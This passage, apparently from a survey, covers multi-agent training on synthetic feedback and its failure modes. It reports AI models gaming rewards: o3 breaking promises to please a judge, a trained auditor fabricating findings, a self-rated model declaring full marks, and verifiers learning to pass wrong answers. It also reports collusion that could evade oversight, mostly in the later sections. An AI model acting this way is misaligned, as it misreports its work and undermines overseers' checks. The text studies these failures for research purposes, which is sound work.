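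With several robots, the code would also have to specify how each responds to the others. A program that fixes every movement in advance fails as soon as one robot is delayed. *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a language model write a series of training tasks instead of movements. The robots then produce their own trajectories through reinforcement learning, which teaches them to react to each other.

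In one of CRAFT's tasks, two robot arms lift a pot together and keep it level. The language model drafts several curricula (sequences of easier tasks that lead up to the full one) and merges them into one. The merged curriculum might start with moving each gripper to its handle and end with lifting the pot to full height. For each step, the model writes a team reward as code, building on example rewards from the researchers. The arms train on that reward, starting from the policy they learned in the previous step.

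A vision-language model then checks the result, using images and measurements such as the pot's height and tilt. If the policy fails, CRAFT queries a vision-language model again for changes to the reward, based on how each part of the reward changed during training. In one case the pot never rose by the required 5 centimetres, because the reward for balance outweighed the reward for lifting. The revised code raised the weight on lifting from 80 to 200 and halved the weight on balance, and the arms then succeeded. CRAFT allows three such revisions per step. If all of them fail, it moves on with the best policy so far, even though that policy failed the check.

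Choi and colleagues compared CRAFT with a version that asked for a new reward after each failure but gave no advice on what to change. Each version had five runs per task:

| Task | Best success rate, CRAFT | Best success rate, no advice | Runs with any success, CRAFT | Runs with any success, no advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-legged robots pass through a narrow gate | 90% | 86% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
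| One robot steadies a seesaw while the other climbs it | 60% | 55% | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Two arms lift a pot | 100% | 88% | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The advice mainly made success more likely. Over the three tasks, 11 of 15 runs had some success with it, compared with 4 of 15 without it, but the best runs with and without it differed much less. Robots that trained on the simulations' built-in rewards mostly never succeeded. The curriculum mattered for the gate and the pot, but on the seesaw, robots did about as well when they trained on CRAFT's final reward from the start. The gate policy worked more than 60% of the time on two real robots without further training.

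### Editing a recording to reverse a preference

PRIMT has a language model make a slightly worse copy of the preferred trajectory to help the reward model identify which steps matter. The language model looks for the steps that seem to explain the preference and changes one of them, for instance by closing the gripper a little late or shifting the arm slightly. It may also smooth the two or three steps on either side, but it leaves the rest unchanged.

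PRIMT keeps an edit only if the changed steps are close enough to the original and the language model judge prefers the original trajectory to the edited one. Neither check runs the edited trajectory in the simulator. If an edit makes the gripper close late, the object might stay on the table, while the later steps still show it in the air. GPT-4o both writes and judges the edits, so it may make the same mistake about which step mattered in both roles.

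The reward model trains on these pairs with an additional loss. Write rₜ for the predicted reward at step t of the original, r′ₜ for the reward at the same step of the edited copy, and Hₜ for a marker that is 1 at edited steps and 0 elsewhere:

L_aux = Σ Hₜ · log(1 + exp(r′ₜ − rₜ)) + Σ (1 − Hₜ) · (rₜ − r′ₜ)²

The total loss is the usual preference loss plus λ times L_aux. The first sum rewards the model for scoring the original higher at the edited steps, and the second rewards it for scoring the two versions equally at all other steps.

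If exactly one step differs, the additional loss only gives the pair more weight. All the other steps are identical, so they get identical rewards and the second sum is zero. The two totals then differ only at the edited step, so the usual Bradley–Terry loss is already log(1 + exp(r′ₜ − rₜ)).

The two losses can differ when smoothing has also changed neighbouring steps. Suppose the language model edits step 10 and smoothing also changes step 8. The usual loss is 0.31 whether the reward model puts a gap of 1 at step 8 or at step 10. If only step 10 counts as edited, L_aux is 1.69 for a gap at step 8 and 0.31 for a gap at step 10, so minimising L_aux moves the credit to the step that the language model edited.

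On both tasks in the ablation, success fell clearly when Wang and colleagues removed the edited trajectories, and also when they kept the trajectories but dropped the additional loss. The learned rewards tracked task progress more closely with both parts. A comparison that only gave the edited pairs more weight would show how much of the gain comes from locating the right step. These results, too, are curves from single-robot tests.

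### Why editing is harder with several agents

Suppose a recording shows robot 1 lowering a cup onto a tray that robot 2 is holding. Robot 1 releases the cup at step 10, and robot 2 carries the tray away at step 11. A language model edits the recording so that robot 1 releases the cup at step 12 instead.

If the edit leaves everything else as recorded, the cup appears on the tray while robot 1 is still holding it. Running both robots' actions in a simulator corrects the physics, but the cup falls because robot 2 still leaves at step 11, whereas a partner that reacts might have waited.

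How much value the late release loses therefore depends on what we hold fixed in the comparison. Suppose a delivery is worth 10, each step of delay subtracts 1, and robot 2 could do a small job worth 1 in the meantime.

| Held fixed for robot 2 | What robot 2 does | Value | Cost of the late release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its recorded actions | Leaves at step 11, and the cup falls | 0 | 10 |
| Its policy | Waits until it feels the weight of the cup | 8 | 2 |
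| Nothing, so it learns again | Does the small job first and arrives two steps later | 9 | 1 |

Holding the actions fixed gives the right answer only if robot 2 can't react, for example because it runs on a timer. Otherwise, this method greatly exaggerates the harm from robot 1's small delay, and a reward model trained on the result would penalize lateness far too heavily.

If we hold robot 2's policy fixed, the late release is a unilateral deviation. Robot 2 then chooses new actions in response, as the later agents do in C3's replays. Generating that response requires access to robot 2's policy and to a simulator or a good world model.

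To find out the effect of a permanent change, such as a slower gripper on robot 1, a designer can let robot 2 learn again. This takes another training run, and the result depends on where learning converges. In a coordination game, the pair could end up at a worse equilibrium than the one they left.

PRIMT's safeguards don't work well for the version in which robot 2 waits. Robot 2's position differs from the recording for several steps, so a limit on the size of the edit is more likely to reject this realistic version than the impossible one. If the additional loss marks only the release as edited, it trains the reward model to score waiting and leaving equally. If it also marks robot 2's reaction, it trains the model to score waiting below leaving, even though waiting saved the cup.

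PRIMT's edits also always make a trajectory worse, so they leave out the profitable deviations that a learner needs for checking an equilibrium.

### Playing the customer

In a conversation, a language model can write the partner's reply after reading the agent's latest message, so the partner reacts to the agent. The remaining task is to check whether the conversation achieved anything.

Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, generate conversations between a customer and an assistant that can look up and change records, such as airline bookings. They settle the correct outcome before the conversation starts. A language model writes a blueprint containing the customer's request, the actions that would fulfil it and the information the customer should receive. The blueprint then has to pass several checks:

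- The actions must run without errors in a simulated version of the company's system.
- They must pass small test programs that encode the company's rules, for example on when a customer may cancel.
- A committee of language models must agree by majority that the actions match the request.

The system returns a failed blueprint to the model that wrote it with a summary of the problems, up to three times for shop tasks and five for airline tasks. These revisions raised the share of valid blueprints from 28% to 70%. To make longer tasks, the system joins blueprints that have already passed and checks the combination, since two acceptable requests can conflict. For example, a customer can't both return and cancel the same order.

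Next, one language model plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the assistant. The customer has the request but no information about the assistant's tools, and reveals details gradually. A simulated customer can drift from its instructions or be persuaded by the assistant to abandon them, so the customer model drafts four replies each time and picks the one that fits best. The final check compares the resulting records and the assistant's answers with the blueprint. About 67% of the simulations passed, and Prabhakar and colleagues discarded the rest.

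They then trained models to imitate only the assistant's side, so only one of the two participants learns. On τ-bench, which tests assistants with a simulated customer in the same shop and airline settings, Llama 3.1 70B improved from 38.2% to 56.2%. GPT-4o, which had played the assistant in the training data, scored 52.9%. A model trained this way can outperform the one it imitates because it sees only that model's successes. But the training mix also contained other data on tool use, and the generated conversations used the benchmark's own tools and rules, so the gain can't be attributed to the simulated conversations alone.

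The quality of the customer's replies also affected the assistant's score. When the customer in the shop test picked the best of four replies, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62.8% to 67.0% and varied less between trials. The customer had therefore caused some of the assistant's apparent failures. A filter based on the final outcome can't separate the customer's errors from the assistant's, so it discards sensible work by an assistant whose customer gave it the wrong information.

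*WRIT* (Gu, Han and Zhou, 2026) varies both the tasks and the customers. Some tasks require a wide search for a single booking. A request for a specific flight takes two look-ups, while a request for the fastest flight on either of two days from either of two airports takes nine. Some simulated customers give a wrong date and correct it later, and others falsely state that a colleague has already approved an exception. As in APIGen-MT, only successful conversations become training data.

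A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters succeeded on 68.0% of tasks in a newer version of the benchmark when trained on 2,000 conversations from WRIT, compared with 40.9% when trained on 2,000 from APIGen-MT. Removing the varied customer behaviour from WRIT lowered success on airline tasks from 61.0% to 49.5%, but hardly changed it on shop tasks. Gu and colleagues explain that airline tasks depend more on refusing requests that break the rules, which an assistant gets little practice at if it is trained only with cooperative customers.

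Both methods can check outcomes precisely, because one customer wants one correct change to a database. Groups with several goals rarely have such a blueprint. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing environments for language model agents are poorly suited to multi-agent settings.

### One model on both sides of a negotiation

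Without a blueprint, a system can weight conversations by how useful they are for training. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) introduces one such method, BOOST. In one of the paper's tasks, a seller negotiates with a buyer over a car. A language model takes the first two steps of a recorded negotiation and writes the rest, playing both sides in turn. The same model then trains only as the seller.

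BOOST gives every trajectory τ, real or generated, a score w(τ), and turns the scores in each training batch into weights that add up to 1. If a batch had only two trajectories, with scores of 1 and 0, their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. Training has two levels:

- The inner level trains the language model on the weighted trajectories.
- The outer level changes the scores so that the trained model does better on a small set of real conversations kept aside for validation.

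Solving the inner problem again after every change to the scores would take too long, so BOOST compares two copies of the model. One copy, ψ, learns from the weighted data alone. The other, θ, starts from ψ and also learns from the validation conversations. The scores then change to reduce

L_val(θ) + α · [L_train(θ, w) − L_train(ψ, w)]

where L_val is the loss on the validation conversations, L_train the weighted loss on the training data, and α a constant. Only the part in brackets depends on the weights. Suppose a generated negotiation has a loss of 0.6 under ψ and 0.9 under θ. Learning from real conversations has made the model fit it worse, so its weight falls relative to that of a negotiation whose loss stayed at 0.5.

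Weighting trajectories unequally reduces the effective number of examples, which Verma and colleagues account for in a bound on performance. Four trajectories with equal weights count as four examples, but with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, they count as 1 / (0.7² + 3 × 0.1²), or about 1.9. The bound gets worse as this number falls and as the weighted data differ more from the real tasks.

The car negotiation used GPT-2, a very weak language model by current standards. The table gives its average reward with two ways of learning from the data. MC predicts the final reward directly, and ILQL builds up its predictions step by step.

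| Training data | MC, little data | ILQL, little data | MC, more data | ILQL, more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 26.7 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 35.3 |
| Real and generated, unweighted | 31.1 | 25.9 | 35.1 | 33.0 |
| Real, weighted | 36.3 | 29.1 | 41.3 | 37.6 |
| Real and generated, weighted (BOOST) | 40.9 | 34.9 | 41.4 | 37.4 |

BOOST beats unweighted data by about 9 or 10 points when data are scarce, but θ also trains on the validation conversations, which concern the same car brands as the test. The last two rows show the effect of the generated negotiations alone. The negotiations raised the reward by 4.6 and 5.8 points with little data, each less than twice its standard error, and made almost no difference with more data.

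When Verma and colleagues had GPT-2 judge its own negotiations and discarded those it classified as failures, the reward with little data fell compared with no filtering, from 31.1 to 20.1 with MC and from 25.9 to 22.6 with ILQL. This may be because both algorithms learn to predict how well a reply will turn out, so they need examples of replies that turned out badly. Poor judgment by GPT-2 is a less likely reason, because having a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, set the weights worked no better.

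BOOST tended to give more weight to generated negotiations that resembled real ones, with a correlation of −0.49 between weight and distance from the recordings. This guards against unrealistic buyers but limits how far the generated data can go beyond what the recordings cover.

The reward is also a weak test of negotiation. As Verma and colleagues describe it, the seller's reward is the number of turns left when the two sides agree, or zero if they don't. The price doesn't affect the reward, so a seller could do well by accepting the first offer.

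### Learning from a team's own successes

Only one participant learns in the customer and car conversations, but a whole team can also train on its own successful exchanges. SiriuS (Zhao, Yuksekgonul, Wu and Zou, 2025), cited in *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), trains teams of language models this way. *MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to a team of three, in which a generator answers a question, a verifier criticises the answer and a refiner writes the final version.

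The generator, verifier and refiner start as copies of one model. For each training question, the generator writes three answers, the verifier writes three critiques of each answer, and the refiner writes three final versions for each critique. This gives 27 trajectories, and a script compares each final version with the known answer. A critique's value is the share of its three final versions that are correct, and an answer's value is the share of its nine. Values above 0.5 count as good, so an answer is a good example if at least five of its nine final versions are correct and a bad one otherwise.

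This procedure holds the later agents' policies fixed but not their actions, because they generate a new response to each message. An answer's value therefore depends on the other agents, and a wrong answer counts as good if the verifier and refiner usually repair it. All three agents then train separately on the same batch of data, so each learns to work with its teammates as they were before training.

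Each agent first imitates its good examples. The verifier and refiner then learn from pairs of good and bad examples through direct preference optimisation. With Llama 3.1 8B, a single untrained model solved 49.5% of competition maths problems, while the trained team solved 57.25% by taking a majority vote over three attempts. The untrained team reached 53.5% with the same voting, so training added 3.75 points. It added 3.5 points on school maths and 2.5 points on common-sense questions.

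Those gains depended on voting. Without it, the trained team scored 52.25% on the competition problems, against 51.75% for the untrained team. A team trained only to imitate good examples also gained little, reaching 53.75% with voting. As in the car negotiation, keeping the failures in the training data seems to have helped. A smaller model without prior instruction training gained much more, rising from 62.25% to 74.5% on school maths.

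Known answers give MALT's data a reference outside the team. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) warns that when one model acts, judges and improves the system without such a reference, the loop can reinforce the model's own errors. It proposes forming a team from copies of the model and training the single model on what the team does better, and reports that this provides a useful training signal. However, the copies still share the model's blind spots, and repeated training on their own output can make that output less varied.

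## How training on synthetic feedback and data fails in groups

Some of the failures described so far are each specific to one method. MAPPA's coach scored regression work higher, MAPL's small agents couldn't reproduce a larger comparator's attempts, winner-take-all credit rewarded agents for being selected, and generated scenes contained landmarks that moved. The failures below have more general causes. Researchers have measured some of them in groups and others only in single models, and a few are so far supported only by argument.

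### One judge, one mistake

Suppose three agents each learn from their own judge, and each judge is wrong in 10% of cases, independently of the others. All three judges are wrong in 0.1% of cases. If one judge with the same error rate serves all three agents, they all get a wrong label in 10% of cases. On average, 0.3 agents per case get a wrong label either way, so the judges' accuracy doesn't reveal the difference.

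| Agents with a wrong label | Three independent judges | One shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 27.1% | 10% |
| At least two | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three | 0.1% | 10% |

A shared judge is better when a single mistake ruins the result, such as when three robots lift a load together and one error drops it (first row). If the agents vote or check each other's work, separate judges are much better (lower rows).

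Judges built on one model with different prompts probably fall between fully independent judges and identical ones. For example, three such judges might each be wrong in 10% of cases. If they share a single verdict in a tenth of cases and err independently in the rest, all three are wrong together in about 1.1% of cases, eleven times the 0.1% rate for fully independent judges.

Training can also hide a mistake that all the agents share. Teammates may learn to work around one agent's bad habit, but if they all learned the habit from the same judge, the judge's labels won't correct it and its scores will look good. This effect has not yet been measured in groups. The closest measurement comes from Sotopia, where one trained agent's scores from GPT-4o rose much more than its scores from people.

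The usual remedy is a committee of judges, like the one that checks tasks in APIGen-MT. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 10% of the time when they always agree. Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes using several scoring rubrics to avoid overfitting to a single preference signal. Different rubrics may catch different faults, but a model that misreads a record may misread it under every rubric. Designers can check whether judges share errors by having people relabel a sample. On 500 pairs, two judges with 10% error rates would be wrong together about 5 times if their errors were independent and 50 times if they shared all of them.

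### Learning what the judge wants

An agent trained on a judge's scores may learn to work out what the judge will reward, rather than just learning to do the task. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers didn't intend. For example, a model might consider writing code that only passes the tests, then decide against it because the judge would probably notice. That model is seeking reward without hacking it, and because it behaves as its designers want, watching its behaviour doesn't reveal the reward-seeking.

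Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a test for reward-seeking in single language models. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the judge rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents implied the reverse. If the copies then behave differently, each in the way it believes the judge rewards, the model is reward-seeking. They used documents instead of stating the judge's preference in the prompt because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

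They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the judge rewards finishing | Believes the judge rewards honesty | Gap in points |
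|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before training on the documents. The 9% figure is therefore more informative, because it shows that the model could keep its promise and mostly did when it believed the judge would reward that.

The late versions also followed the judge's supposed taste in programming style more often, on average across 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents in general. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the judge's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

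The effect may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. o3 and Olmo 3 were trained differently in many ways, so this result doesn't show what made o3 more reward-seeking.

#### Why varied training might make it worse

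Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it starts out very rare.

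Suppose 10,000 training updates are split evenly across environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be reinforced at most 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, and at most 10 times if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the judge rewards can be reinforced in all 10,000 updates in either case.

Variety in training is also the standard remedy when a model learns the wrong goal, because the wrong goal and the right one can lead to different behaviour in new situations. Højmark and colleagues point out that this remedy may fail with reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the judge will reward gets a high reward in the new situations too, so training does not penalise its reward-seeking.

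#### A remedy that worked for one model

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a single language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. When they scored each investigation separately, Haiku learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were more robust. They also found that training had to include targets with nothing to hide. With half of the training devoted to avoiding false alarms, Haiku scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and kept a score of 99.6 for avoiding false alarms.

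The harmless targets help because raising the alarm would always be right if every target had a hidden behaviour. Similarly, a team's verifier should see plenty of correct answers during training, or it may learn to criticise everything.

#### What carries over to groups

The training pressure acts on each model separately, so it should also affect every trained agent in a team. So far, the remaining claims are supported only by argument.

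The main new danger is that agents may stop checking each other. Suppose a solver writes answers, a verifier can reject them, and both receive a judge's score for the final result as their reward. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the verifier loses reward by rejecting it. The solver learns to write such answers and the verifier learns to let them through, so the verifier catches only mistakes that the judge would have caught anyway. A separate reward for the verifier, based on errors confirmed by a person or a script, would remove this incentive.

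Groups also add variety to training, since each new role or partner is in effect another environment. If varied training makes agents more reward-seeking, as predicted, training with many partners could do the same. Researchers could test this by changing one agent's beliefs about the judge while keeping its teammates the same.

### Lazy agents

Free riding has been easier to measure in groups. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies pairs of language model agents that take turns on maths problems. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors progress, and a reasoning agent does the calculations. The agents share weights but have different prompts, and both are rewarded if the final answer is correct.

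In teams trained with an earlier method, ReMA, the reasoning agent often returned blank messages or repeated its partner's. Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed. The reasoning agent's influence rose slightly early in training and then fell almost to zero. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the trained team averaged 52.0% on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for the untrained team and 55.1% for a model trained alone.

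#### Does the formula cause laziness?

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to ReMA's training formula, which divides each turn's update by the number of turns in the run to keep long runs from dominating. If a two-turn run and a four-turn run both succeed, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in the short run and 1/4 in the long one. Early in training, runs with a lazy agent have fewer turns, so their successes are reinforced more strongly.

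But the formula also penalises each turn of a short failed run more, again by 1/2 against 1/4, although Zhang and colleagues state that short failed runs are penalised less. ReMA compares each run with the average for the same problem, so the stronger rewards and penalties would roughly cancel if short and long runs succeeded equally often. The division can amplify an advantage that short runs already have, but it doesn't explain where that advantage comes from.

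The shared reward is a simpler explanation, because it gives the reasoning agent the full reward for its partner's work. In the survey of orchestration, Zhang uses "credit diffusion" for a related problem that arises when every agent gets the same credit.

#### Rewarding influence

Prompting the agents not to give trivial responses raised the trained team's score on MATH500 slightly, from 74.4% to 75.6%. Zhang and colleagues' method, Dr. MAMR, drops the division by the number of turns and rewards messages that influence the next one, averaging the influence over similar messages from different runs. It also lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and restart. It rewards a restart if hiding the discarded work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

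Zhang and colleagues removed these parts one at a time and tested the 7-billion-parameter team on four of the benchmarks. Averaging their results gives:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ReMA | 41.0% |
| Dr. MAMR | 50.0% |
| Dr. MAMR with the division by turns | 45.0% |
| Dr. MAMR without the reward for influence | 43.6% |
| Dr. MAMR without restarts | 47.2% |

Every part seems to improve accuracy, but these figures don't measure laziness. In a separate measurement, both agents' influence grew during training with Dr. MAMR. Training was also more stable than with ReMA, whose reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

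Across all seven benchmarks, Dr. MAMR beat the single trained model by 3.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 4.4 points at 14 billion. More than half of the 4.4-point lead comes from two small tests, and the team solved just three more problems than the single model on each, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

Influence is also an imperfect measure of contribution. A confident mistake can influence a partner as much as a good idea, and only the reward for the final answer penalizes it. A checker that finds no errors may have little influence even when it is doing its job. The paper's formula for influence also seems to have its sign reversed. It takes the log-probability of the next message with the earlier message hidden and subtracts the log-probability with it visible, so a message that makes the next one more likely gets a negative score. This is probably a misprint, since the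 agents' influence grew.

### Delegating too much

An orchestrator can have the opposite problem and create sub-agents that the job doesn't need. Moonshot ran into both problems with Kimi K2.5. Left to itself, the orchestrator tended to do all the work alone, which the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* calls serial collapse. Moonshot therefore added a reward for creating sub-agents. But an orchestrator can collect that reward by creating many sub-agents without dividing the task in a meaningful way, which the report calls spurious parallelism. A third term rewards sub-tasks that the sub-agents finish:

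r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

Here r_perf is the reward for the quality of the final result, and λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero over the course of training.

Suppose a solved task earns a reward of 1, and the orchestrator solves 60% of tasks when it works alone and 50% when it splits them up. If splitting also earns a bonus of 0.3, the average reward is 0.8 for splitting and 0.6 for working alone, so training favours the worse strategy. Once the bonus is gone, the average for splitting falls to 0.5 and training favours working alone. This correction works only if the orchestrator still tries working alone often enough to discover that it's better. The reward for finished sub-tasks discourages the orchestrator from assigning impossible sub-tasks, but it can still earn that reward by assigning trivial ones.

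Moonshot also limits an episode's critical steps, which measure how long the work takes when sub-agents run in parallel. Each stage counts the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If three sub-agents share 12 steps equally and the orchestrator takes one, the stage counts as 1 + 4 = 5. If one sub-agent does 10 of the 12 steps, it counts as 11. The limit therefore rewards an even division of work. It also removes the benefit of creating useless sub-agents, but it doesn't penalize the steps they waste. Adding twenty that each run for four steps would leave the count at 5 while raising the sub-agents' total from 12 steps to 92.

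*SwarmBench* (2026) measured how well different models act as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average but saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. Kimi K2.5 may delegate more than is useful, but the benchmark doesn't show whether its training reward is the reason. Uneven division of the work could produce the same result.

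It is also hard to tell from an ordinary record whether a sub-agent was needed. Zhang calls the value of an orchestrator's decisions to create sub-agents non-identifiable. A run with ten sub-agents doesn't show what two would have achieved, so finding out requires replaying the run with fewer.

### Labels that expire

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. While the second driver keeps left, a judge correctly labels keeping left as better for the first. If the second driver switches to the right, the correct label reverses, even though the road, the rules and the judge have not changed.

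Old labels can then outweigh new ones for a long time. Suppose the system has 1,000 labels from before the switch and collects 100 correct ones per round afterwards. If all labels count equally, the new ones need more than ten rounds to outweigh the old ones. They need five rounds if each label loses 20% of its weight per round, roughly as in MAPL's MARLHF variant, and two if each loses 80%, roughly as in MADPO. But forgetting faster leaves the reward model with fewer examples to learn from.

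Whether a label stays correct when other agents change their behavior depends on what the reward model receives as input. Two drivers both keeping left is a good outcome even if the second driver later switches to the right, so a label on that joint trajectory stays correct if the model receives both drivers' actions. A label on the first driver's action alone becomes wrong after the switch. Labels for early moves in a long task can also become wrong, because a move's value depends on what teammates do later. For example, handing a part to a colleague is useful only while that colleague still comes to collect it.

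Correct, up-to-date labels can also fail if both drivers act on them at once. If one keeps left and the other right, each driver's label favours switching to the other's side. Both switch and are mismatched again. Updating one driver at a time solves this immediately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a more general problem, in which several reasonable ways to interact are incompatible with each other, and lists it as a possible cause of conflict.

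Experiments with groups have measured effects similar to those predicted in the driving example. In CODA's multiplication game, partners' outdated actions ruined coordination. MAPL's agents usually did better with fresh pairs, but those pairs also covered new behaviour, so the gain can't be attributed to replacing expired labels alone.

### Partners that fit only each other

Agents that train together can settle on conventions that other agents may not share. If two pairs of drivers train separately, and each pair is equally likely to choose the left or right side of the road, drivers will always pass their own partners safely. But there is a 50% chance that the pairs chose different sides, and then a driver from one pair will fail to pass a driver from the other safely. With ten independent two-way conventions like this, agents trained separately would agree on all ten in an average of only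 one in 1,024 pairings, however well they perform with their original partners.

Synthetic data can strengthen this habit. When a team trains on its own successful runs, as MALT's agents do, messages that suit the current teammates become training examples. The evaluator and generator that Zeng and colleagues trained did well partly because they had adapted to each other. That adaptation might become a weakness if a designer replaced one of them with a newer model.

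Copies of one model may have an additional way to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses agents that expect a sufficiently similar opponent to make the same choice they do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents would both cooperate and get 3 each. If one of them wrongly assumes that a different model is similar, it may cooperate alone and get 0.

This failure, too, has so far been argued but not demonstrated for training on synthetic feedback. A simple test is to train a team several times and exchange members between runs. Five runs of a two-agent team give 5 original pairs and 20 mixed ones. If the original pairs succeed 90% of the time and the mixed pairs 50%, much of what the agents learned works only with the partner they trained with.

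The obvious remedy is to train each agent with partners from other runs and earlier stages. This may reduce performance with the usual partner, and it adds the kind of variety that could favour reward-seeking. Another approach is to look for conventions that strangers could work out independently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites many researchers who argue that the choice of equilibrium should respect a game's symmetries. On an unmarked road, for example, left and right are interchangeable, so nothing in the situation favours either. A painted arrow breaks the symmetry and gives strangers a reason to choose the same side.

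### Losing variety

A group that trains on its own output can lose strategies even if the judge is perfect. Suppose a team knows ten equally good strategies and uses each a tenth of the time, so two of its runs have a 90% chance of using different strategies. Each round, the system keeps a random sample of successful runs and trains the team to use strategies in the same proportions as the sample. After 20 rounds, the chance that two runs use different strategies falls to about 11% with samples of 10 runs and about 74% with samples of 100.

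Any difference in quality speeds this up. If one strategy succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and only successes become training data, the ratio of the first to the second grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. If both are equally common at the start, the first is 38 times as common after 20 rounds. That's fine while the first strategy remains better, but if a partner changes and the second becomes the right choice, the team may hardly ever try it.

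*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses mathematically how a single model loses strategies during reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The paper divides the model's possible outputs into strategies and derives how the probability of each strategy changes. Outputs with an above-average advantage become more likely, and the model gradually stops producing the others.

The loss of variety also makes a group's majority vote less accurate. If three voters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they have all learned the same strategy and make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

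Separate training runs may preserve more variety than one long run. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a single small model, Qwen3.5-2B, on its own ratings of its answers, from 0 to 9, with no criteria given. Sixty runs from the same starting model produced models that differed somewhat from each other. Some claimed humanlike feelings, some wrote strings of hyphenated words, and at least one learned to declare that its answer deserved full marks.

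Zhong calls this a toy project, and this kind of variety is of little use to a team. But the project shows that a group of copies from one run would all inherit whatever that run happened to reinforce. Mixing copies from several runs would avoid this, but discarding the useless runs would require an outside check, such as known answers or human labels.

### Collusion and harm to outsiders

The failures described so far make a group worse at its task, but a group can also do its task well at someone else's expense. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Agents can collude without communicating or intending to, and even agents that share a goal can collude if the goal itself is bad for others.

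In the earlier example of two competing shops, labels based on their total profit favoured high prices. Labels based on each shop's own profit can have the same effect when the shops meet repeatedly. Suppose the shops face the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating means keeping prices high, and each shop answers a price cut by cutting its own price from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping prices high is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + …, or 30. Cutting the price earns 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 13. High prices are therefore stable, although each shop considers only its own profit. The same holds for any discount factor of at least one third.

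*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes evidence of such behaviour from studies of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. In markets with two competing stations, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by 28%. The algorithms set prices using data such as competitors' prices and the weather, so the result shows that automated pricing can reduce competition, but not how much AI feedback would add to this effect.

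One possible remedy is to include the harm to customers in the labels. If customers lose 5 when both prices are high and the judge subtracts half of that from each shop's payoff, mutual high prices are worth 0.5 per round to each shop. Mutual low prices are worth 1, so the shops gain nothing by both keeping prices high, even over many rounds. A smaller penalty may not be enough. If the judge subtracts only 1 from each shop's payoff, mutual high prices are still worth 2 per round and remain stable at a discount factor of 0.9.

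Using separate judges for the two shops wouldn't solve the problem, because in the repeated game each shop's own labels already favour high prices. But a shared judge could make collusion harder to detect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that agents' decisions may become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication. Two agents trained by the same judge could learn matching strategies without communicating, so monitoring their messages wouldn't reveal the collusion.

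Collusion also threatens methods for overseeing AI systems, many of which assume that one system will expose another's faults. But training agents to cooperate less can't be a general remedy, because in some settings they already cooperate too little. In GovSim, a set of simulations in which language models share resources such as a fishing lake, even the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. Those agents needed to restrain themselves together. The two shops do the same when they keep prices high, but their customers pay for it.
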